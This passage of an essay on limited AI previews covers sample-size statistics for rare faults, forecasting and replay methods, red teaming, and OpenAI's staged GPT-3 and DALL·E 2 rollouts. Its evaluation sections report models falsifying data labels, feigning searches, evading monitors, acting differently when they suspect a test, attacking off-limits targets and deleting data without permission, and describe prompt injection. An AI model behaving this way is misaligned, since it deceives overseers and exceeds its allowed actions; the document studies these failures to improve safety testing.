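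The standard is much looser about accuracy. It tells developers to take technical measures to reduce errors, but treats gross inaccuracy as one of the 31 risks mainly for sensitive services such as medical information. ChinAI's *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report (CAICT 2025)* reported that in tests by a Chinese state research institute, all 15 models made up information more than 10% of the time. The tests didn't assess the approval system, and some of the models may not have gone through it. Still, a chatbot could meet the standard's main numerical threshold while inventing facts at that rate, because the two tests measure different things.

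### Fairness and the head start

When demand for a preview exceeds supply, people sell their invitation codes. After the AI agent Manus opened by invitation in March 2025, sellers on the Chinese second-hand marketplace Xianyu listed codes for up to thousands of dollars. Codes for OpenAI's Sora 2 video app appeared on eBay that autumn. Asking prices are higher than what buyers pay, but resale at any price harms the preview because the developer no longer knows who its testers are, and people it would have rejected can buy access. Tying each code to a named account helps, although people can sell accounts too. A free lottery among verified applicants is fairer and gives the developer a more representative group of testers.

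Early access can also give companies a commercial advantage, since a partner may spend months building products before its rivals see the model. Governments can create the same advantage through the order in which they approve products. TechNode (2023) noted that the first Chinese chatbots to open might benefit because they differed little from their competitors. Early access to cyber-capable models also brings a security advantage. Anthropic's Project Glasswing first admitted mostly large organisations. Techzine reported that the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, got access to Mythos 5 only after months of negotiations, and did not get the newer version 5.1. The Next Web reported that the standoff had already led the bank BNP Paribas and the French developer Mistral to start work on a European alternative.

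Supporters of "differential access" want developers to use early access to favour defenders over attackers, with tighter limits for more dangerous models. A developer would encourage as many defenders as possible to use a model with modest hacking ability. It would release a stronger model in tiers. Makers of operating systems and security products might get nearly all of its abilities, smaller security firms and vetted researchers a partly restricted version, and everyone else a version with the ordinary safeguards. With the most dangerous models, the developer might admit only a few organisations, or keep the model to itself and test other people's systems for them.

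The argument for giving a small group of large firms access first is that when the maker of a widely used program finds and repairs a flaw, all its customers can benefit, including those who never use the model. Refusing everyone access would also leave defenders without help while capable attackers turned to other models or stole one. The argument depends on the developer choosing firms by how many people they protect.

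Critics reply that hospitals, schools and water utilities are attractive targets with small security budgets, and that a supplier's fix doesn't protect them until they install it. Many also run old or custom-built systems that no supplier maintains. Critics add that checking applicants takes time, which favours organisations with lawyers and security staff. Organisations with early access also become targets, because an attacker who steals one employee's login may gain access to the model. Finally, critics object that the developer gets to decide who counts as a defender, and may favour its best customers.

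Whether differential access works depends largely on how quickly repairs reach people outside the first group, because the head start ends once attackers get a similar tool. A developer that wants to justify a narrow first group on these grounds could publish its admission criteria, reserve places for organisations that protect poorly funded services, and pay for help installing the repairs. It could also report how many of the flaws participants found have been fixed on customers' machines, which is a better measure of protection than the number of flaws discovered.

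## Choosing how many testers: what a small preview can detect

Even a representative group of testers will miss faults that are too rare for its size. A preview without incidents is reassuring only if a fault would probably have caused one, and a developer can calculate that probability before admitting testers.

### The rule of three

Suppose each user has the same probability p of encountering a certain fault during the preview, independently of the other users. A single user avoids the fault with probability 1 − p, so all n users avoid it with probability (1 − p)^n. The probability that at least one of them encounters it is therefore 1 − (1 − p)^n.

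According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the outside evaluator Apollo Research gave Astra the same simulated research task 10,000 times, and the model falsified data labels in 17 runs. At that rate, a test of 100 runs would have had an 84% chance of missing the problem. The older GPT-5.6 Sol falsified labels in 36 of 100 runs, so 100 runs were plenty to detect the problem in that model.

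A fault that never appears in a preview may still exist. By convention, the highest rate it could plausibly have is the rate p at which a preview of that size would have had only a 5% chance of missing it. Setting the chance of a miss, (1 − p)^n, equal to 0.05 and taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so p is about 3/n. Statisticians call this 95% upper bound the rule of three. It applies when n independent trials show no event, and the approximation is good once n is above 30 or so.

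If 1,000 users try a product without incident, the rule of three still allows an incident rate of up to 0.3%. Among 100 million users, that would be 300,000 people. The real number may be zero, but the preview is too small to tell. Tests of drugs and self-driving cars have the same limitation.

The rule also gives the number of testers needed to see a fault of known rarity, which is about 3/p.

| Fault affects one user in | Testers needed for a 95% chance of seeing it once | People affected among 100 million users |
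|---|---|---|
| 10 | 30 | 10 million |
| 100 | 300 | 1 million |
| 1,000 | 3,000 | 100,000 |
| 10,000 | 30,000 | 10,000 |
| 1 million | 3 million | 100 |

Chatbots are an especially hard case because people use them so heavily. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (Dorman, Gillman and colleagues, 2026) argues that events nobody saw during development are likely to become prominent once the public uses a model. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) gives the example of a model that wrongly complies with one prompt in a hundred million. A test of a million prompts would probably miss the fault, but ten billion prompts from the public would trigger it about a hundred times.

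### When the assumptions fail

These figures are the best case because they assume that the developer notices every event. If monitoring catches only a fraction s of them, seeing one takes about 3/(ps) users. When testers report one fault in ten, a one-in-a-million fault takes 30 million users to find instead of 3 million. The fraction is hard to know because missed events leave no record, but a developer can estimate it by planting known violations in the logs and counting how many its monitoring finds. The fraction can also fall from one model to the next. OpenAI found that Astra's written reasoning revealed less about its misbehaviour than earlier models' did, and that Astra could sometimes evade monitors when told to. Finding no violations in the logs is therefore weaker evidence of good behaviour for Astra than it was for earlier models.

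Monitoring also produces false alarms, which matter more as the real event gets rarer. Suppose misuse occurs in one chat in 10,000 and a safety classifier catches all of it, but also flags one harmless chat in 1,000. About ten of every eleven flags will be false, and human reviewers may not have time to reach the real misuse.

Counting chats instead of users makes a preview look larger than it is. People tend to use a product in similar ways from day to day, so someone's hundredth chat usually reveals less than their first. The effective sample is n/(1 + (m − 1)r), where n is the total number of chats, m is the number per user, and r is the correlation between chats by the same user, from 0 if they are unrelated to 1 if they are all alike. If 1,000 users hold 100 chats each and r is 0.05, their 100,000 chats are equivalent to about 17,000 independent ones. The upper bound on the incident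 rate after a preview without incidents then rises from 3 in 100,000 to about 18 in 100,000. Admitting new users helps, but extending the preview hardly does, because at that correlation 1,000 users can never provide more than the equivalent of 20,000 independent chats.

Selection bias invalidates these formulas. If vetting excludes everyone who would use a video generator to humiliate a classmate, the preview will produce no such videos, however many testers it has.

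A preview can also miss a problem by leaving out the situation in which it occurs. OpenAI planted a tempting but off-limits target beside very difficult hacking problems, and Astra never attacked it. The UK's AI Security Institute ran a simulated hacking exercise in which internet access seemed to be on by accident. When the instructions didn't mention internet access, Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs. When the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly, it still did so in 2 of 500. Astra often suspected that the exercise was a simulation, so these rates may not carry over to real systems. But even many more runs of OpenAI's test would not have revealed what the institute found by changing the situation.

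The rate can also change after launch. Attackers copy tricks that work, much as people competed to make Google's AI Overviews fail after the first screenshots spread. A preview measures the rate before that begins, and the rule of three can't be used to estimate how far it will rise.

### Comparing two safeguards

Developers often want to know whether a new safeguard works better than the old one, which takes far more users than spotting a single event. With half the users on each safeguard, the number needed in each group is roughly

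(1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two rates. The 1.96 corresponds to 5% significance, meaning a 5% risk of finding a difference when there is none. The 0.84 corresponds to 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of finding a difference that is really there.

Suppose the old safeguard lets through an incident for one user in 10,000 and the new one for one in 20,000. Telling them apart takes about 470,000 users per group, although 30,000 would probably be enough to see at least one incident with the old safeguard. With 470,000 per group, the developer would expect about 47 incidents with the old safeguard and 24 with the new one. With a tenth as many users, it would expect about five and two, and chance alone often produces a gap of that size. If the new safeguard cut incidents by only a fifth, each group would need about 3.5 million users.

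Detecting changes in common events takes far fewer testers. If a filter wrongly blocks 5% of legitimate requests and a revised version blocks 2.5%, about 900 requests per version, each from a different user, are enough to show the difference. A small preview can therefore show that a filter blocks fewer legitimate requests long before it can show that the filter still stops rare disasters.

### Forecasting rare behaviour from small tests

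Researchers have tried to get more information from each test instead of adding testers. A model can answer the same query differently each time, so a request for a dangerous recipe might get a refusal 999 times and useful instructions once. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) calls the chance of the bad answer the query's elicitation probability. Developers can use it to measure how close each query came to causing harm, even if no harmful answer appeared in the test.

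The method uses only the worst queries. It converts each elicitation probability p into a score, −log(−log p), and plots the scores against the logarithm of the share of queries that score higher. The highest scores tend to fall near a straight line, so the researchers fit a line to the top ten and extend it to rarer queries. With 1,000 test queries, for example, they can use the growth in risk from the worst 1% to the worst 0.1% to forecast the worst 0.001%, which is roughly the most dangerous query in a launch with 100,000 queries.

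Researchers tested the forecasting method on Anthropic's Claude models, using machine-written requests for instructions on making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk from the worst of 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the truth 86% of the time, compared with 72% across all the sizes they tried. Even with that wide margin, a forecast can distinguish a risk of one in a hundred from one in a million. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, which is the dangerous kind of error because it gives developers false confidence.

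Jones and colleagues drew their test queries and simulated launch from the same source, so their study could not show what happens when the public asks for different things. They acknowledge this, and say they didn't study attackers who adapt. They also tested forecasts only for launches up to 1,000 times larger than the test, while a popular chatbot's launch may be millions of times larger than its preview. They suggest basing forecasts on real queries from a small beta test. A modest preview could therefore be useful for forecasting even if nothing went wrong in it.

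Schwarzer and Niekum tested the same method on real prompts that a public dataset had marked as toxic. For all eleven language models they tried, the method underestimated how likely the model was to begin its reply with an offensive word. They show mathematically that this happens when the launch includes a rare type of input that the small test lacks. Swearing is a mild fault, and the models were much smaller than leading commercial ones, so we can't tell from this result how wrong a forecast about weapons would be. Still, the method erred in the same direction for all eleven models, which is a good reason to treat such forecasts as a minimum.

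One proposed remedy is to train the model so that its worst failures follow the forecast line. In two simplified settings, this training cut the squared forecast error without making the models riskier. The error fell by a factor of 60 in a game about keeping a password secret and by a factor of 14 in a grid of squares with hidden traps. A developer would have to choose in advance which failures to train on, so the remedy doesn't help with failures nobody thought of.

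Another method makes the failure more common and then corrects for this. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) describes altering a model's internal activity to create an unsafe version, sampling harmful answers from it, and weighting them by how likely the original model was to produce them. With 500 samples, this can estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000, for which ordinary sampling would need tens of thousands of samples. The method estimates the chance of a harmful answer to a particular query, but a developer also needs to know how many people will send it, which only real use can show.

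### Replaying real conversations through a new model

Traffic replay tests a new model on conversations that people have had with an older one. The developer removes the older model's last answer from each conversation, has the new model write a replacement, and counts how many replacements break the rules. This gives the developer hundreds of thousands of realistic trials without exposing any users to the new model.

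*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) tested this at OpenAI on about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. The researchers removed identifying details and used only conversations from people who allow OpenAI to use their data to improve its models. Another model graded the answers for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as hateful content or lying about having used a tool. For GPT-5.4, the researchers fixed their final forecasts before looking at how the model behaved after launch.

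Replay was good at predicting whether a kind of misbehaviour would become more or less common. Among the 13 banned types of content whose real rate changed by at least half, it got the direction right for 12 (92%), against 7 (54%) for OpenAI's usual test of difficult prompts. With only 13 types, the gap is less certain than the percentages suggest. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that the predicted rates were typically off by a factor of 1.5.

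Replay did not clearly beat the much simpler method of assuming that the new model would misbehave exactly as often as the old one. For GPT-5.4, replay was more accurate on 11 of the 20 categories but no better on average. Replay is therefore most useful when a new model behaves differently from its predecessor, though the developer can't know in advance when that will be.

Its worst prediction was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses a web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something. Replay predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 answers for GPT-5.4, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the replay system and the live product, which engineers can reduce. They also found that replay would have exposed calculator hacking before the release of GPT-5.1, the model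 in which it first appeared. That is encouraging, but it is only one case, and the fault was fairly common.

Replay is still subject to the rule of three. With 700,000 samples, the limit for seeing a single example is about one in 230,000. OpenAI similarly says that replay can't be expected to measure behaviour rarer than one in 200,000 messages. Recognising a new kind of misbehaviour is harder than counting a known one, so the researchers assumed that their audit would need at least ten examples. They also allowed for up to ten new kinds at once, and together these assumptions raised the limit to about one in 35,000. A fault at that rate would occur nearly 30,000 times in a billion messages.

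Agents are harder to replay because one that deletes a file or sends an email during a test could cause the harm the test is meant to predict. OpenAI therefore has another model imitate the responses of the agent's tools. In the most recent example, from September 2026, it ran 54,218 past coding tasks by its own staff through both GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra. Monitoring flagged serious misbehaviour, such as deleting data without permission, in 73 of Sol's runs and 34 of Astra's. At those rates the comparison formula requires about 30,000 tasks per model, so the test was large enough to conclude that Astra received fewer flags.

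It is less clear that Astra would behave as well in real use. Its reasoning showed awareness of a possible test in 9.6% of the replayed tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol and 0.76% in the original work. When OpenAI excluded tasks where either model showed this awareness, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags. This makes it less likely that Astra was only behaving well for the test, though a model can suspect a test without writing it down. OpenAI also cautioned that its employees' tasks differ from its customers' and treated the result mainly as evidence about internal use.

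Outsiders can run a weaker version on public data. Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a collection from 2023 and 2024, and were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. Neither source contains the follow-up questions that people will ask a more capable model, or the new uses they will find for it. A company launching its first product has no past conversations to replay, and a preview is an obvious way to collect some.

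### Automated red teaming

Automated red teaming can find faults that would almost never appear in an ordinary sample. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes using reinforcement learning, or training by trial and reward, to find attacks on its browser agent. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in a web page or other material the model reads. OpenAI later built a dedicated attacker called GPT-Red, which it uses only internally. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that GPT-Red was weak at attacks that unfold over several messages and had limited ability to carry out those hidden in images, both of which human testers continue to cover.

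Test results show whether an attack exists, but not how many users will try it. When people attack on purpose, the number of attempts matters more than the number of users. In OpenAI's own tests, Astra resisted 99.79% of hidden-instruction attacks, up from 96.23% for its predecessor. If every attempt had the same independent 0.21% chance of success, someone who tried 1,000 times would have about an 88% chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts aren't independent, because a skilled attacker learns from each failure and a model may block one approach every time. The security firm Gray Swan also accounted for repeated attempts by estimating the chance of at least one success in 15 attempts, which was 8.5% for Astra and 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

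Red teaming and previews complement each other. Once red teamers find an attack, a developer can search the preview's logs for similar attempts, so monitoring catches a larger fraction of events.

### What small previews detect well

Small previews are good at finding common faults. Thirty users have about a 96% chance of revealing a problem that affects one user in ten, and a developer often needs only one clear report to fix it. Confusing menus, failed logins and slow answers are usually common enough to be found this way, and they appear without anyone misusing the product.

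Simulation can catch some of these faults before the first tester arrives. *Screen Before You Serve* (2026) reports that batches of 100 simulated conversations with a customer service agent took less than ten minutes to run. They exposed failed attempts to use tools and a server set up without the component that reads the agent's tool requests. By the rule of three, a batch of that size will usually catch faults that affect at least 3% of conversations. Unlike a preview with real customers, the batches didn't test the live systems behind the tools, because the simulated tools returned made-up responses.

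Small previews are even better at detecting wrongly blocked requests. Vetted testers mostly have legitimate purposes, so most of the blocks they meet are mistakes, and people who can't finish their work tend to complain. OpenAI wrote that its cybersecurity safeguards for GPT-5.6 Sol blocked about ten times more potentially harmful activity than those for earlier models. Users could retry wrongly blocked requests on a less capable model, and OpenAI planned to use what it learned from real use to reduce this disruption. A preview with a few hundred security professionals can measure the disruption well, but it is nearly useless for estimating how many attackers the safeguards would stop.

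A developer can choose the size of a preview by starting from the harm it would tolerate at launch. If it expects 10 million users and would accept at most 100 of them meeting a certain fault, the highest acceptable rate is one in 100,000. Showing that the rate is no higher takes 300,000 testers without an incident, or 600,000 if monitoring catches half the events. That is too many for most limited previews, but a developer can reach that number in steps. After n users without an incident, the upper bound on the rate is 3/n, so a next group ten times as large could have up to about 30 incidents. That may be acceptable if the fault wastes an hour of someone's work, but if it could help someone make a weapon, even one incident is too many, and the developer has to block the capability before it widens access.

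## Restricting uses at the start and lifting the limits in stages: GPT-3 and DALL·E 2

A developer that can't admit enough testers to find rare faults can limit what the first users do with the product. OpenAI did this with the text generator GPT-3 from 2020 and the image generator DALL·E 2 in 2022, and removed the limits in stages both times. *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, Shevlane's dissertation on how AI researchers share risky work, covers OpenAI's change of approach after GPT-2. People could download GPT-2, but OpenAI kept GPT-3 on its own servers, where it could change the rules later.

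### The GPT-3 private beta

On 11 June 2020 OpenAI launched the GPT-3 API, an interface that let developers' programs send text to the model and get text back. OpenAI (2020) wrote that it was starting with a private beta because it couldn't anticipate everything people would do with the technology. It said it would cut off anyone using the model for purposes such as harassment, spam, radicalisation or astroturfing (faking grass-roots support).

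According to Educative's *Accessing the OpenAI API*, applicants filled in a form about their background and reasons for wanting access, and OpenAI admitted them in batches. By September it had received tens of thousands of applications. Flowrite's *How we got access to GPT-3 in 5 days* describes how a startup got around the queue by emailing Greg Brockman, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, after noticing tweets that suggested this worked. An unofficial route like that favours confident, well-informed applicants.

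Developers who were given access could only experiment. To offer an app to the public, they also had to pass OpenAI's production review. Reviewers asked whether OpenAI supported that kind of use, how risky and open-ended the app was, who would use it, and how the developer would deal with misuse. Open-endedness was a key factor because an app that writes unlimited text on any subject is easier to abuse than one with a narrow purpose. OpenAI suggested limiting topics, capping the length of inputs and outputs, filtering the text, or having a person check it.

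In its review form, OpenAI asked developers for a short video of each feature, including how the app handled at least one irrelevant or inappropriate input. Developers also had to justify any request for more than the default allowance of text. OpenAI typically answered within two business days with an approval, a refusal or more questions. Packt's *Exploring GPT-3* noted that approval helped OpenAI plan its computing resources as well as prevent misuse.

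OpenAI's detailed rules could be very specific. In *Confused with the use case guideline*, a developer on OpenAI's forum quoted one that allowed some summarising apps if they used the content filter and accepted no more than 150 tokens (short pieces of text, often parts of words), or roughly a paragraph. The developer understood from a reply that splitting a 600-token text into four requests might be acceptable. If so, the cap did little to limit how much text an app could process. In February 2021, OpenAI made clear that it did not allow apps that generated tweets or Instagram posts. It also banned apps that led users to think a person was replying.

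OpenAI wrote some of these rules while developers were already building apps. In *Understanding the Guidelines for Chatbots*, another forum discussion, a developer complained that OpenAI had disallowed their app halfway through development. The reply explained that OpenAI allowed only chatbots with a clear business or other useful purpose, because chatbots could give false medical information, encourage self-harm or spread prejudice.

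OpenAI's *GPT‑3 powers the next generation of apps* (2021) reported that by March 2021 more than 300 apps were using the model, and that it was producing 4.5 billion words a day. Someone reading 250 words a minute for eight hours a day reads 120,000 words, so reading all of it would have taken about 37,500 people. Staff could review the design of each app but would have needed software to check all their output.

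### Misuse that OpenAI had not expected

AI Dungeon, a text adventure game made by the startup Latitude, gave the first public sign that reviewing designs wasn't enough. OpenAI had given Latitude early access to GPT-3 and presented the game as an example of what the model could do. Wired's *It Began as an AI-Fueled Dungeon Game. It Got Much Darker* (2021) reported that OpenAI required most customers to use its filters but had exempted Latitude. In April 2021, a new monitoring system at OpenAI revealed that some players were getting the game to write sexual stories involving children. OpenAI told Latitude to act at once and later required it to use the filters.

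Latitude's account, AI Dungeon's *OpenAI and Filters*, differs on who raised the problem, saying that Latitude found out that players were publishing such stories and then contacted OpenAI. The game had launched in December 2019 on an earlier OpenAI model, and Wired found that players had complained online in its early months that it sometimes wrote children into sexual scenes unprompted. A reviewer who read the players' forums could have learned this before OpenAI approved the game's use of a stronger model.

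Latitude built its own filter in a hurry, and this caused new harm. Players complained that phrases such as "8-year-old laptop" triggered warnings. Latitude banned some players by mistake, and its staff read private stories until August 2021. It later acknowledged that the model had written some of the offending passages, partly because of unsafe material in the training data, and that it had banned some players for text they hadn't written. If OpenAI had tested the filters with the game before launch, it could have found the false alarms while few players depended on the game.

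In its March 2022 account of lessons learned, OpenAI reported stopping hundreds of "actors" trying to misuse GPT-3. The company had prepared mainly for political disinformation and malicious software. It also found people promoting dubious medical products and role-playing racist fantasies, and said it had either not anticipated such misuse or not expected so much of it. It admitted responding slowly in some cases because it had no clear policy on them. Other developers can use these findings as a list of things to look for, but not to judge how common each problem was, because OpenAI did not publish a breakdown.

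A footnote to the same account describes the clearest test of a particular limit. OpenAI had capped the length of outputs because earlier influence campaigns had involved people writing long misleading articles. It let a small number of customers generate longer text and found that the caps had little effect on rule violations. It came to think that short posts, which can make misleading content seem more popular, might be the greater danger. A developer can test almost any limit this way, by lifting it for a few customers, comparing violations, and keeping the limit only if it reduces them.

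### Opening sign-up before ending approval

OpenAI ended the GPT-3 waitlist on 18 November 2021, 17 months after launch, so developers in supported countries could sign up and start experimenting immediately. OpenAI (2021) attributed the change to progress with its safeguards, which by then included a free content filter and models that followed instructions better. In Axios' *OpenAI's GPT-3 gets a little bit more open* (2021), OpenAI's Peter Welinder said the rate of misuse the company had identified was "really, really low". That rate excludes any misuse OpenAI missed, and AI Dungeon's players had been posting about their problem long before the company's monitoring detected it.

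OpenAI kept its review of apps before launch and published a list of banned content, including hate, harassment, malicious software and political campaigning. It banned adult content, apart from sex education and wellness, because its system couldn't reliably tell acceptable material from harmful material. It was sensible to relax the rules for individual experimentation before those for apps, because a person experimenting alone can do less harm than an app with thousands of users.

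According to the changelog in OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), developers could, from 25 October 2022, launch an app as soon as they had submitted it for review. The registration form asked them to confirm that they complied with OpenAI's policies and were sending end-user IDs, codes that distinguish an app's individual users. With these codes, OpenAI could trace abuse to one person without shutting down the whole app. On 9 November, it dropped registration as well and relied on automated and manual monitoring.

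On 1 March 2023, OpenAI's *Introducing APIs for GPT‑3.5 Turbo and Whisper* attributed the end of review to better automated monitoring, and a company spokesperson gave another reason in TechCrunch's *OpenAI will no longer use customer data to train its models*: "the overwhelming majority of apps were approved during the vetting process".

That approval rate could mean that review was a waste of time, or that published rules and the prospect of review had already deterred the worst applicants, who would return once both were gone. OpenAI could have tested this by letting a random sample of new apps skip review and comparing how often they and the reviewed apps broke the rules.

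TechCrunch also noted that automation would let OpenAI approve more customers while it was under growing pressure to make a profit. The cost of reviewing a growing number of apps may well have played a part. ChatGPT's popularity can't be the reason registration ended, because the changelog shows that it ended three weeks before ChatGPT came out.

### DALL·E 2, from 200 testers to open sign-up

OpenAI followed the same pattern with the DALL·E 2 preview, in less than six months. It began in April 2022 with 200 artists, researchers and other trusted users. It asked them not to share realistic images that included faces, and to report problematic results. On 18 May, Jang (2022) announced in *DALL·E 2 research preview update* that OpenAI would start admitting up to 1,000 people a week from the waitlist. Jang believed the request about faces had been effective in limiting harm and said it would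 stay for the time being.

By about 21 June, OpenAI was letting users share realistic faces if the faces were invented, as The Decoder's *OpenAI's DALL-E 2 may now generate faces* reported. By July it was rejecting uploaded photos with realistic faces and attempts to depict public figures. It was also using technical measures to stop the model from reproducing real people's faces.

On 20 July, OpenAI started inviting a million people from the waitlist. At its announced pace, it would have admitted about 9,000 people from the list in the previous nine weeks, less than a hundredth as many. OpenAI's *DALL·E now available in beta* (2022) also introduced prices. Each credit covered one request, and users got 50 free credits in their first month and 15 a month after that. They could buy 115 more for $15. They also gained the right to sell their images, including those they had made during the preview.

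Around 19 September, OpenAI let users upload and edit photos with faces again. In an email quoted in *OpenAI Starts Letting DALL-E 2 Users Edit Faces on Synthetic Images* (2022), the company mentioned people who wanted to try out hairstyles or change the backgrounds of family photos. Gizmodo quoted another passage of the email, about a reconstructive surgeon who had used DALL·E to help patients picture their results. ForkLog noted that the terms still prohibited uploading pictures of people without their consent. However, software can't tell from a photo whether the person in it has agreed.

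OpenAI removed the waitlist on 28 September, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI removes waitlist for DALL-E 2, its powerful text-to-image AI generator* (2022). More than 1.5 million people were already using DALL·E to make over 2 million images a day. Open sign-up was therefore a smaller jump in users than the July invitation, but it ended OpenAI's remaining control over how fast people joined. By 3 November, DALL·E had more than 3 million users, according to OpenAI's *DALL·E API now available in public beta* (2022).

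### What the May 2022 figures cover

In the May update, Jang reported that users had created over 3 million images during the preview. OpenAI's system had flagged less than 0.05% of "downloaded or publicly shared images" as possible violations of the content policy. Human reviewers confirmed about 30% of those flags, and OpenAI deactivated the accounts responsible.

The percentage therefore covers only images that users downloaded or shared publicly, not all 3 million. The Decoder reported it as a share of all generated images, an easy mistake because Jang gave the total first. OpenAI did not publish the number of downloaded or shared images, so the number of violations is unknown. Even if users had downloaded or shared all 3 million, there would have been fewer than 1,500 flags and at most about 450 confirmed violations. The confirmed rate was below roughly 0.015% of downloaded or shared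 images, or one in 6,700.

The figures leave out prompts that the filters refused, so they don't show how many people tried to make banned images. They also leave out violations that the system failed to flag. OpenAI had picked the first testers itself, so the figures are weak evidence of how a million newcomers would behave.

These figures are more useful for planning staffing. At the September volume of 2 million images a day, the same flag rate would have produced up to 1,000 flags a day, about 700 of them false. A team of reviewers could have checked that many flags, but not every image.

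### Why each limit ended

| Limit | When it ended | Evidence or reason OpenAI gave | What took its place |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3: waitlist | 18 November 2021 | Better safeguards and more confidence in detecting misuse | Open sign-up, with review of apps before launch |
| GPT-3: caps on output length | Undated; OpenAI reported the finding in March 2022 | A pilot in which caps had little effect on violations | More concern about short, misleading posts |
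| GPT-3: waiting for an app's approval | 25 October 2022 | Later, that it had approved most apps and that monitoring had improved | Launch on submission, with end-user IDs |
| GPT-3: registering apps | 9 November 2022 | The same | Automated and manual monitoring |
| DALL·E 2: no sharing of realistic faces | About 21 June 2022 | New protections for real people's faces, described in July | Blocks on face uploads and public figures |
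| DALL·E 2: up to 1,000 new users a week | 20 July 2022 | Lessons from the preview, including a fix for bias | Invitations to a million people, with credits and prices |
| DALL·E 2: no uploads of faces | About 19 September 2022 | Users' requests, stronger filters and new detection methods | A rule requiring consent, with monitoring |
| DALL·E 2: waitlist | 28 September 2022 | Safety improvements learned from real use | Open sign-up, with filters and monitoring |

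OpenAI tied only some of these changes to specific findings. The clearest example is the pilot of longer text, in which the company tried lifting the limit and observed the result. The bias fix is also clearly linked to the preview. Early users had flagged biased pictures, and OpenAI said in *Reducing bias and improving safety in DALL·E 2* that their reports helped it design and evaluate a new technique. With this technique, DALL·E produced a more diverse set of people when a prompt such as "a firefighter" didn't specify race or gender. In an internal evaluation, users were 12 times more likely to say that the images included people of diverse backgrounds. This was a real improvement, but it has little to do with whether a million people would make deceptive pictures.

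OpenAI claimed in its July and September announcements that its filters had become more accurate, but it gave no error rates. Outsiders can't tell whether the improvement was large enough to justify the wider access, or whether OpenAI had decided to expand access regardless and improved the filters in the meantime.

Money and computing capacity influenced the July expansion. The safety work may have made the company willing to invite a million people, but OpenAI (2022) wrote in its timeline of the project that the beta came "with pricing, which enabled onboarding over 1 million users". A monthly limit on free credits also keeps computing costs predictable.

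Competition is a more plausible influence on OpenAI's decision to allow face uploads again in September. Stable Diffusion, an image generator that anyone could download and run without OpenAI's restrictions, had come out in late August. Verdict linked the decision to competition from Stable Diffusion and Midjourney, both of which restricted users less. OpenAI didn't mention rivals in the email, and its customers had good reasons for wanting the feature. But competition gave OpenAI a commercial reason to drop the ban on uploads and also weakened the safety argument for it, because a ban protects fewer people once anyone who wants to misuse a photo can use another program. Stable Diffusion's release can't explain the July invitation, which came a month earlier.

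OpenAI had anticipated part of this. DALL·E 2's risk document warned that even a harmless preview could motivate others to invest more in similar technology, as quoted in a press report in the AI Incident Database.

### From approving each use to monitoring all of them

OpenAI's steps with GPT-3 amount to a procedure that other developers can follow:

1. Admit a small group and require approval for each public use. Record the reasons for every refusal.
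2. Use the approved apps' traffic to build filters and monitoring, and have developers send codes for their individual users.
3. Open sign-up for experiments, but keep approval for public launches.
4. Let developers launch first while reviewers check afterwards. Compare the violation rate with the rate under prior approval.
5. Drop review for ordinary uses if the rate hasn't risen, and keep it for the few where one mistake would be too costly.

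OpenAI did not publish the kind of comparison described in step 4. Without one, a developer can't tell whether a review was unnecessary or was working unnoticed.

Monitoring has an important advantage over approval because it covers what people do with a product, whereas a reviewer approves only an idea and a two-minute video. AI Dungeon was a legitimate game with an attractive pitch, and a reviewer could hardly have predicted from a form what some players would type into it. Monitoring also lets developers launch sooner, because they don't first have to persuade a reviewer that their idea is acceptable.

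A reviewer can stop a harmful app before anyone uses it, but monitoring normally catches it only after the harm has begun. Detection may take minutes for an obvious violation and months for a kind of misuse the system hasn't been trained to recognise. Monitoring also doesn't show what the text is for. A hundred friendly messages might be a customer service test or the start of a romance scam, and OpenAI would have asked which on the old form. When registration ended, OpenAI also lost an up-to-date list of what developers were building, which would help it decide which apps to check when a new danger appears.

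Monitoring reduces users' privacy because software, and sometimes staff, examine their conversations. AI Dungeon's players objected to this, as did Jason Rohrer, a game designer whose Project December let people talk to chatbots, including one that a man had modelled on his dead fiancée. Futurism reported that OpenAI required an automated monitoring tool, among other terms, and began cutting off the service in 2021 after Rohrer refused. Better software can't remove the trade-off between privacy and monitoring. In March 2023, on the day it announced the end of pre-launch review, OpenAI also introduced a default 30-day limit on keeping API customers' data, with stricter options available. The limit protects users but leaves investigators with less data to review if they recognise a pattern late.

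OpenAI has since brought back approval for some uses. Its policies from 20 November 2026 require it for national security, intelligence and law enforcement work, and for services that resell or pass on direct access to its models, but not for apps that only use a model to power their features. OpenAI's *November 2026 Usage Policies update* (2026) lists the rule on passing on access as a change but gives no reason for it. One likely reason is that OpenAI may be able to see the requests that come through a reseller but not who is making them. OpenAI may also let particular partners do things that its policies otherwise prohibit, after reviewing the partner, the proposed use and the safeguards. Each exception covers only the partner, use and conditions that OpenAI has approved.

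## Monitoring a preview and changing it while it runs: Bing Chat in 2023

Monitoring protects users only if the developer acts on the results. In February 2023, the chatbot in Microsoft's Bing search engine produced hostile replies in long conversations. Ten days after launch, Microsoft limited every conversation to five exchanges, then raised the limit in steps. It published some of its usage figures and many of its reasons along the way, so outsiders can follow the decisions almost day by day.

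### The first ten days

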